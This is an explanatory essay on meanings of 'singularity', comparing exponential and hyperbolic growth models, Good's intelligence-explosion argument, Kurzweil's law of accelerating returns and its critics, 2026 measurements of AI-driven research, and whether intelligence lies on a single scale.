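# Are there singularities other than intelligence explosions?

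## What do people mean by a singularity?

In writing about the future, a singularity is a claimed break in human history caused by accelerating change. The idea is older than the computer industry, and people use the word for several quite different events. The best known is the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better successors, the successors do the same with greater skill, and machine intelligence grows rapidly. Other writers mean a point past which humans cannot predict anything, the merging of humanity into a larger organism, or a crisis that begins when the world becomes too interconnected to stay stable. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature and complained that authors often conflate several of them.

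The word comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, for instance by going to infinity. In physics, the usual example is the centre of a black hole, where in theory density becomes infinite. Outside those fields, people use the term more loosely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who had done much to spread it, explained in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) that he meant a place where some regularity fails and the rules change profoundly, and that nothing has to become infinite there.

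### Two kinds of growth

Whether anything would become infinite depends on the kind of growth, and two kinds are easy to confuse. Let x be the size of the thing that grows, t the time, and a a positive constant. Exponential growth follows the equation

dx/dt = ax

In exponential growth, the amount added in each unit of time is proportional to the amount already there, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. The size at time t is x = x₀e^(at), where x₀ is the starting size and a is the growth rate. The quantity keeps doubling at regular intervals forever, but it is finite at every date.

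Hyperbolic growth follows an equation that looks almost the same:

dx/dt = ax²

Now the percentage rate is ax, which rises as x rises. To solve the equation, divide both sides by x² and integrate. It turns out that 1/x falls at the steady rate a, starting from 1/x₀, which gives

x = 1/(1/x₀ − at)

When a × t reaches 1/x₀, the denominator is zero and x is infinite. With x₀ = 1 and a = 0.1, that happens at t = 10.

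| Time | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

Both quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 10 percent per unit of time. Rough measurements from the first few units might not be enough to tell them apart. But the hyperbolic quantity takes 5 units of time to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within 10 units.

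In the strict mathematical sense, growth has a singularity if it would reach infinity at a definite date (a finite-time divergence). An exponential curve stays finite at every date, so a forecaster who calls a date on one the singularity must have some other reason for choosing it.

Sandberg treats both curves as cases of one equation for the growth of knowledge, dx/dt = gx^φ, where x is the amount of knowledge, g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth. With any exponent above 1, x becomes infinite in a finite time. If g is 0.1 and x starts at 1, this happens at t = 20 for an exponent of 1.5 and at t = 1000 for an exponent of 1.01.

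Hardly anyone thinks that a real quantity will reach infinity, and some growth economists reject every model with an exponent above 1 for that reason. Sandberg finds this too hasty, because a model can fit the present and the near future well and then stop applying as other factors come in. He cites Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that an infinity in a model is a sign that the real system will change regime. That seems a fair defence of using such models, but it leaves open what the new regime would be. The growth might stop, or something else might take over.

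Forecasts about intelligence depend heavily on the choice of curve. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years. In a hyperbolic model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad also distinguishes two senses of "accelerating". It can mean that a quantity adds more each year than the year before, as in both exponential and hyperbolic growth, or that its percentage growth rate rises, as in hyperbolic but not exponential growth.

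### Where the word and the argument came from

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann that centred on the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

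Ulam's account of the singularity is only that one sentence. The wording is his, though later writers often print it as a quotation from von Neumann, and he does not make clear which of them brought up the singularity. He gives no mechanism and mentions no thinking machines, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its present scientific curiosity and turn to entirely different things, so the break they discussed may have been as much cultural as technical. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. Both men would have known this, but it is impossible to tell whether they meant anything by it.

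A mechanism came from the statistician Irving John Good. Alan Turing had already predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and Good had sketched the design loop in 1959, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records in a timeline of early ideas. The version that people cite is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

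1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

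The first two steps establish that such a machine would be a better designer than any human, but not that it could design a machine better than itself. Good compares the machine with any one person, while building such a machine may take thousands of people and decades of accumulated work.

The move from step 3 to step 4 also has a gap. Suppose each generation is better than the last but the gains halve each time, so that capability goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and so on. Capability then keeps improving but never reaches 2. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, and Good's five steps contain no reason to expect that. Calling one machine "better" than another also assumes that machines can be ranked by intelligence.

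Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He thought one would probably be built in the twentieth century, which was wrong. He also expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a prediction that has proved much more accurate.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) combined Ulam's term with Good's mechanism. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and argued that existing models of the world would fail once it was created. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he extrapolated from what he calls the law of accelerating returns to predict a "rupture in the fabric of human history" around 2045.

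### Three schools

The word "singularity" had come to mean so many things that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and an advocate of the intelligence explosion, sorted its users into three schools. He distinguished each school's modest core claim from its much bolder strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, where he places Kurzweil, starts from the observation that technological change speeds up further technological change. People expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, so they expect too little. The school's strong claim is that change also follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as artificial intelligence will arrive.

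Vinge represents the event horizon school, which holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by being able to play at its level.

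The intelligence explosion school, which Yudkowsky traces to Good, holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. Good's argument does not include this condition. If it holds, progress speeds up, though not necessarily along a smooth exponential, until it runs on the timescale of transistors instead of neurons, and superintelligence arrives before physical limits stop the process.

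One can accept all three core claims together, and Yudkowsky thinks they support each other, but the strong claims contradict each other. His example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of what computer chips can do, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This person contradicts the strong event horizon claim by predicting what transhuman minds will do. They also contradict the strong explosion claim, because progress should run well ahead of the old trend once such minds are doing the research. The strong explosion claim also conflicts with the strong event horizon claim, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. Anyone who says that superintelligence will surge up to the limits of physics is predicting something about the world beyond the horizon.

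Evidence for a singularity in one sense can therefore be evidence against a singularity in another. For example, if machines took over most research and technology stayed exactly on its historical curve, that would be evidence for Kurzweil's kind of singularity and against Good's.

### What a singularity hypothesis has to specify

Yudkowsky disliked most of the other definitions of the singularity he had seen because they had no separate premises and conclusion. One old definition placed the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest. He asked what would make that moment interesting apart from the definition.

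Thorstad uses a template that answers the complaint, taken from *Singularity Hypotheses*, the introduction by Eden, Moor and colleagues to a 2012 collection of essays. A singularity hypothesis has three components: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the accelerated growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version that Thorstad attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, and the discontinuity is that humanity's fate comes to depend largely on how people interact with those agents.

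Eden and colleagues list other quantities that people have claimed to be accelerating, including computations per second per dollar, the total output of goods and services, and the density of energy flow. Their oldest technological example is the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 measured progress by the amount of coal that society consumed. In 1909 Adams drew history as a curve approaching a vertical line and put the end point at about 2025. Eden and colleagues find this date remarkably close to modern forecasts, but the match is probably a coincidence, since coal consumption has little to do with the mechanisms that later authors propose.

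Acceleration and discontinuity are separate claims, and either might hold without the other. Sandberg describes a case, based on a sketch of Yudkowsky's, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level. It impresses nobody for a long time, then passes through the narrow range between the least and most able humans and keeps rising. This could be a drastic break without any acceleration. Eden and colleagues require both acceleration and discontinuity, so they would not call it a singularity, although the difference might not matter to the people living through it.

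Fast growth can also fizzle out. Logistic growth, for example, follows the equation dx/dt = r(K − x)x, where r is a constant and K is an upper limit. The curve is almost exactly exponential while x is small compared with K, but it later flattens out just below K. Early data can therefore look the same whether or not there is a limit. This is why Thorstad stresses that the growth has to be sustained. How long depends on the break an author has in mind. Many advocates of the intelligence explosion have in mind machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, so they need growth to continue through a very large increase in intelligence. An author who expected a break when machines matched human researchers would need much less growth.

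The template leaves out the cause of the growth and the observer's point of view. Two authors can agree on what grows and on its curve but disagree about what could stop it, because one attributes the growth to machines that redesign themselves and the other to a growing stock of shared ideas. A future that no human can follow might also be intelligible to the minds living in it, so the break would exist only for some observers. Any account of a singularity therefore raises four questions: what grows, what causes the growth, what breaks, and for whom?

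## What does Kurzweil claim, and how does it differ from an intelligence explosion?

Ray Kurzweil thinks the power of information technology began growing long before the electronic computer and will keep growing through the arrival of human-level AI. He measures this power mainly by how much computation a dollar buys. He defines the singularity as the period when technology changes too fast for unaided human brains to follow. His account includes machines that design better machines, but his dates don't depend on them because he gets the dates by extending a trend.

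### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolution speeds up because each stage produces the tools for the next. He counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. DNA made faster biological experiments possible, and computer-aided design made it quicker to develop new computers. Success also attracts money and effort, so the growth rate should rise. He calls the result double exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate grows exponentially.

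Kurzweil agrees that every method eventually reaches its limits, and his law accounts for this. Progress from a single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve, as in logistic growth, and levels off as the method nears its limits. By then engineers have a strong reason to develop a different method, which starts its own S-curve. Overall progress can therefore stay exponential even though no single method's progress does.

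His main evidence is a plot of calculations per second per $1,000 for 49 machines. The series runs from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. According to Kurzweil, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that the gain over a century was a trillionfold and that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars had affected it.

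The least secure part of the law is the claim that a new method will replace each old one, since four past replacements do not guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. The most recent machines in his series are all graphics processors, which perform many calculations in parallel but are still integrated circuits. The trend has continued past 2019, but without a clear change of method.

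### The equations

Kurzweil restates his model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the speed of computation per unit of cost, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. This is plain exponential growth.

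To get the double exponential, he adds N, the resources that people spend on computation, and assumes that these grow exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to N times V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate of W is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which keeps rising. But it is finite at every date, and so is W.

Better computers add to knowledge and knowledge improves computers, but this feedback alone produces only exponential growth. The extra acceleration comes from spending, N, which in the equation depends only on time and would grow just as fast if computers never improved. In his prose, however, Kurzweil says that success attracts resources. If we model this by making spending proportional to knowledge, W, then dW/dt is proportional to W². Growth is then hyperbolic, and W reaches infinity in a finite time.

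The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already tried such variants. He begins by letting innovations multiply each other's effects, as a better circuit and a better algorithm do, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate without help, then dW/dt = 1 and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also contribute in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = 1 + V, and the solution is

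V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

This goes to infinity at t = 0. Well before then, it is almost exactly exponential. The computers contribute as much as the people when V = 1, at t = −0.69. The time V took to double when people worked alone is also 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). So if speed used to double every two years, it becomes infinite two years after computers begin to contribute as much as people.

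| Growth of knowledge, dW/dt | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to W | speed is proportional to knowledge | exponential, no singular date |
| proportional to e^(ct)W | spending also grows exponentially with time | double exponential, no singular date |
| W + W ln W | knowledge also gains from a network effect | double exponential, no singular date |
| 1 + W² | people work steadily, and both the speed and the number of computers grow with knowledge | infinite at a definite date |
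| 1 + e^W | people work steadily, and innovations multiply each other's effects | infinite at a definite date |

Moravec thought that V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of knowledge takes longer to search. But he found that the infinity still occurs even if V is e raised to the square root or fourth root of W.

Kurzweil knew about these versions, and he notes in his appendix that any growth rate of the form W^a, with a above 1, makes W infinite at a finite date. He rejects them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the data up to 2005 matched a double exponential. Neither reason is very strong. A model can be right until it meets a physical limit, as Sandberg argued about infinities in general. And in Moravec's model, data from before computers become major contributors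 would look much like an ordinary exponential trend, so a good fit to past data can't rule that model out.

### Why 2045?

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical account published in 2025, quotes Kurzweil's two main predictions, that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI.

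Kurzweil's original reasoning for 2045 also used a factor of a billion, but a different one. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he chose that year because the machine intelligence created in it would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He puts a human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and the human race at 10 billion brains, which gives 10^26. Once $1,000 buys that much computation, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much. The appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, puts the world's yearly resources for computing at roughly a trillion dollars. It also dates the $1,000 price to around 2049, so the match with 2045 is only approximate.

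The curve is smooth at that point, and 2045 is the year in which it passes a threshold that Kurzweil chose. With the formula in the appendix, a threshold a thousand times lower would move the date from 2049 to about 2042, and one a thousand times higher would move it to about 2055. This helps Kurzweil in one way, because if growth is that fast, it hardly matters which threshold he picks.

Kurzweil granted in his 2001 essay that, mathematically, there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". The writer Kevin Kelly later objected that an exponential looks the same everywhere, so a singularity would always seem near. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, rather than to a point of infinite density. As an example, he said that only a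 few thousand people cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, but that it changed the world when it grew from 10 million to 80 million, which was also three doublings.

It seems right that equal percentage growth can have very unequal consequences. But then the date of the singularity depends on how much computing it takes to transform human life, and we can't learn that from a growth curve.

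In Kurzweil's account, the break also exists only for people who remain unenhanced. He expects the pace of change to overwhelm them, while people who merge with their machines continue to understand what is happening. He regards the resulting intelligence as a continuation of human civilization.

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), as Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports, but the predicted increase in intelligence changed. In its description of the book, the publisher promises intelligence enhanced "a millionfold" by 2045, a thousand times less than the earlier billionfold.

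His description of the trend changed too. In 2001 he was struck that the points for his 49 machines curved upward on a logarithmic plot instead of forming a straight line. Talking about the sequel on Science Friday, he called the same kind of plot "an absolutely straight line", which means ordinary exponential growth. Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* gives his figures as 0.000007 calculations per second per constant dollar in 1939 and half a trillion now, a rise of 75 quadrillionfold. That is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 18 months.

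Later figures suggest that the second level of acceleration failed to appear. David Honigmann, who reviewed the sequel in *The Spectator*, writes that a dollar bought around 12 million computations per second in 2005 and around 48 billion by the time of his review, a 4,000-fold gain. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines implies a gain of nearly 500,000-fold between 2005 and 2024. The exponential trend held up very well, but the double exponential behind the original 2045 calculation did not. Going from human level in 2029 to a million times that in 2045 would take 20 doublings, or one about every ten months. At the recent pace of one about every 19 months, 16 years would bring only a thousandfold gain, though better software and more spending could make up the difference.

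### Selected data and extended curves

Early in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil charts milestones from the big bang to the internet, with the gaps between them shrinking steadily. The milestones came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who is one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. Kurzweil presented them as coming from 15 independent sources. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) objects that one of the 15 was his own average of 13 others, one consisted of his own guesses, and another had reached him without dates, which he filled in himself. He also objects to the use of a biology assignment that a professor had posted online.

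A larger problem is that people remember recent events better. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) recalls someone telling him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the internet. If events seem less important the longer ago they happened, milestones will seem to crowd together near the present no matter when someone draws up the list.

Extending the milestones does give a date for a singularity. In Modis's exponential fit, each milestone brings about twice as much change as the last and comes after about half the wait. The next ones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and change would become infinite within a year after that. This did not happen. But Kurzweil had already told Kelly that nobody should extend the milestone charts this way, and that they were only meant to show that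 change had accelerated. If so, they don't support the 2045 date, and the case for it has to rest on computing.

Modis argues more generally that nature contains no exponentials, only S-curves that have not yet flattened. He adds that a chain of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, which also flattens. To estimate the ceiling, he starts from Kurzweil's remark that technology is now near the "knee" of the curve, where growth starts to look explosive. In past cases such as US oil production, he places the knee between 3 and 28 percent of the ceiling. He concludes that computing has less than a hundredfold growth left after its knee.

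Modis undermines this argument by also showing, correctly, that an exponential has no knee. Where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. His own forecasts from S-curves have also done badly. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the US and the EU to level off for some time at 33 percent of the population, but by 2022 well over half of those people were online. His chart for Moore's law stops at 10 billion transistors per microprocessor, with the curve flattening in the late 2020s, but Thorstad's figure for the best circuits of 2022 is 114 billion. There must be a ceiling, but Modis had no reliable way to find it.

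In his reply, which follows Modis's chapter in the 2012 collection, Kurzweil says he had already made the same point about S-curves. He puts the physical limit of computing trillions of times above the level at the time. He also dismisses most of Modis's counterexamples, including economic output, car accidents and population, because the law concerns only the price-performance and capacity of information technologies.

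That is narrower than his earlier claims. The 2001 essay applied the law to all of technology, and the 2005 appendix derived exponential economic growth from it. The narrow law is easier to defend but supports less, since a transformation of human life also needs progress in medicine, energy and manufacturing. An online *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses him of cherry-picking technologies that fit, and its commenters offer some that don't, such as aircraft. One commenter cites the speed record for crewed aircraft, which dates from 1976.

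In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann even doubts that technology in general has accelerated. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent. He thinks he has seen less change himself. It's hard to know how much weight to give this comparison, because he picks his examples as freely as Kurzweil does and they stop in 2008. His point about Moore's law seems stronger. The semiconductor industry adopted the law as a road map and spent enormous sums to stay on it, so its regularity is partly the result of a plan. Other fields have no such plan, and Nordmann objects to people who apply the same curve to brain implants or medical tests.

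### When the researchers are machines

Kurzweil can be right about the trend even if there is no intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion in *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics. In an intelligence explosion, the growth comes from the machines themselves, and the past trend matters only for getting the first of them built.

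Chalmers's argument needs a premise that he calls the proportionality thesis: whenever systems become more intelligent, their skill at designing other such systems rises in proportion. This fills a gap in Good's argument, which gave no reason why the gains shouldn't shrink with each generation. If a system is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers and also 10 percent better at design, its successor should gain another 10 percent, and so on. (The thesis treats intelligence as a quantity on a single scale.)

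Even so, proportionality only gives exponential growth per generation. If every generation takes a year, growth is also exponential in time, and there is no singular date. A singular date requires the generations to get shorter.

Suppose that the researchers are programs, and that it takes them two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. At double speed, they get through the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

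2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the programs run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and only a day and a half of the four years remains. In practice some physical limit would stop the doublings. But here the mechanism determines the date, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

Thorstad thinks such arguments fail because they assume, as the example does, that every doubling takes the same amount of research. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the US, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity with vastly more labour and capital. Thorstad adds that machine researchers would face the same problem, because discoveries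 get harder no matter who makes them.

In the example, if each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. Growth slows down if the research needed rises faster than that, but if it rises more slowly, the series still has a finite sum. Thorstad's chip figures are well below this threshold. The research needed rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, which is around 14 percent more for each doubling than for the last. At that rate, the sum is 4.7 years instead of 4.

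So diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, and Thorstad acknowledges that some models with diminishing returns still produce one. But the calculation assumes that research speeds up exactly as fast as the chips do, and he has two good reasons to doubt that.

One is bottlenecks. If a tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast. In the example, no doubling could take less than a fifth of a year, so the doubling times would have no finite sum and there would be no singular date. Computers would still end up doubling in speed almost five times a year.

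His other reason is that more computing power may add disproportionately little intelligence. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose 33 million times in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. However, whether gains look linear depends on the units. In chess and Go, every extra 100 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by roughly the same factor, so the odds grow exponentially as the rating rises linearly.

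Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's evidence for proportionality, which is that Alan Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet he could design a computer and the average person could design nothing much. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example concerns skill at design and not intelligence. It also comes from the very beginning of the field, when easy ideas were still plentiful. I think Thorstad is right, so the thesis needs evidence from much later in the process.

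Bottlenecks affect some kinds of self-improvement more than others. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. AI systems could write better AI software, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chips and the factories that make them. The software loop needs no new factories, so it could start first and run fastest, but it could run short of computing power for experiments or run out of better algorithms to find. The hardware loops are slower because factories and power plants take time to build, but they could keep growth going after software gains run out.

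Kurzweil's chart would not show a software explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms. The chart measures calculations per dollar, which can stay on trend while better algorithms do more with the same number of calculations. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil cites a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

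### The 2026 measurements

Thorstad challenged advocates of the intelligence explosion to produce a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. A good candidate now is the time horizon, which the evaluator METR defines as how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

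If the doubling time were fixed, time horizons would grow exponentially and would not become infinite on any date. But METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling every seven months, so the percentage growth rate seems to have risen. AI speeding up its own development could explain the rise, but so could companies' much higher spending on chips and researchers, and time horizons don't show how much each contributed.

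Anthropic's figures are more direct evidence about the cause. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Suppose, generously, that leading 26 percent of the work means producing 26 percent of the results, and that the human researchers produce as much as before. Total output would then be about 35 percent higher than without Claude, so the feedback is real but modest so far. In Moravec's model, the sharp upturn comes around the time computers contribute half, and a share that went from under 1 to 26 percent in six months could reach half quite soon. But the share could rise to 100 percent without an explosion if each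 further improvement became hard enough to find, so what matters is whether the lab makes faster progress as the share rises.

### Has the singularity begun?

Several leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity has begun, or nearly has. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collects their statements. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk has made the same claim since January. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, said humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity".

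Musk, Hassabis and Altman don't seem to mean the same thing by "singularity". Musk's reason, that AI is already superhuman at many things, concerns what AI can do, not how fast anything is growing. It also falls short of Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Hassabis's foothills metaphor suggests gradual progress with the main event still ahead, which would fit Kurzweil's smooth curve or the early part of an explosion. Altman's remark, as quoted, doesn't make clear which sense he means. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the word and talks about "the AI exponential". Taken literally, an exponential has no singular date, but his company also says that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, which is much closer to Good's mechanism.

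If the singularity means an intelligence explosion, it had at most begun. Axios notes that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, and that no company had a system that could repeatedly build better successors with minimal human guidance. In Kurzweil's sense, 2026 was just another point on the curve, 19 years before his threshold of 2045. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. AI clearly meets that definition, but so did the computers that engineers were using to design chips when Kurzweil wrote his essay in 2001.

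## Must intelligence lie on a single scale for it to explode?

An intelligence explosion seems to need a scale on which intelligence can rise, because without one it isn't clear what would explode. Good wrote of machines that design "better" machines, and Kurzweil predicted machine intelligence a billion times as powerful as that of all humanity. Both descriptions suggest a single scale with worms near the bottom, humans well above them, and future machines far above humans.

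### The charge against Kurzweil and Bostrom

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) objected that Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional and to assume that the set of intelligent agents is "totally-ordered in the mathematical sense", although neither discusses intelligence at length in his books. In a total order, for any two minds, either one is more intelligent than the other or they are equal.

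In his final draft, Müller had written "well-ordered", a stronger condition. In a well-ordered set, every level except the highest has a next level directly above it. A quantity that varies smoothly has no next level, because there is always another value between any two. The published wording is therefore fairer to Kurzweil, whose curves are smooth.

The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, which describes AI as of early 2026, no longer contains the sentence. It still mentions "obvious weaknesses" in equating intelligence with processing power, but that is a separate objection, since intelligence could lie on a single scale even if processing power is a bad measure of it. So the evidence for the charge has to come from what Kurzweil and Bostrom wrote.

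The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote the passages that best support it. In 2005 Kurzweil expected narrow AI, meaning systems that do one useful job at least as well as humans, to "continue to become less narrow" as its methods grew more flexible. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that the best AI was "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He thought a machine might roughly match that baseline, later match all of humanity combined, and eventually far exceed both.

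Kurzweil's passage is weak evidence for the charge, because we don't have to rank all minds to say that a system becomes broader as it handles more tasks. His billionfold figure is better evidence, since it puts machines and humans on one numerical scale. Bostrom's passage partly supports the charge. If AI is below humans on every reasonable metric, nobody has to choose between the metrics. But a machine that improves unevenly will match humans on one metric years before it matches them on another, so somebody has to pick a metric before there is a single moment of parity.

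### Three minds and three tasks

Suppose that three minds take tests on three tasks, with up to 10 points for each.

| Mind | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 8 | 8.3 | 9.5 |

One agent dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. C dominates both A and B, so it has the highest average however the tasks are weighted, as long as no weight is negative.

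A is better than B at task 1 and worse at tasks 2 and 3, so neither dominates. Equal weights favour B, and weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 favour A. If tasks 2 and 3 count equally, A scores higher once task 1 has more than about 45 percent of the total weight. Until someone chooses the weights, neither is more intelligent than the other, and they aren't equal either. A ranking that leaves some pairs unordered like this is called a partial order.

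With more tasks, it soon becomes rare for one mind to dominate another. If two minds were equally likely to score higher on each task, independently of the other tasks, the chance that one would dominate the other would be 1 in 4 with three tasks, 1 in 512 with ten, and about 1 in 500,000 with twenty. Dominance is more common if minds that are good at one task tend to be good at the others. How strongly the abilities of AI systems are correlated is an empirical question.

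But an explosion involves only a line of descent in which each machine designs the next. If every machine in the line dominates its predecessor, the line is totally ordered, even if most other pairs of minds have no ranking. Good's ultraintelligent machine would likewise dominate any human, as C dominates A and B.

### From a ranking to an exponential curve

Even a complete ranking of minds would not be enough to support Kurzweil's curve. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished comparative concepts, such as "warmer", from quantitative ones, such as temperature, and Chen (2026) applies this distinction to intelligence in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. Exponential growth requires a quantitative concept of intelligence, and a ranking provides only the comparative concept "more intelligent".

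Suppose that five successive machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. These scores grow exponentially, but if they only record which machine is better, any other numbers in the same order would do as well. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear growth. Raising 2 to the power of each score gives 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, where each number is the square of the one before. So if a ranking is all we have, it is neither true nor false that the machines' intelligence grows exponentially.

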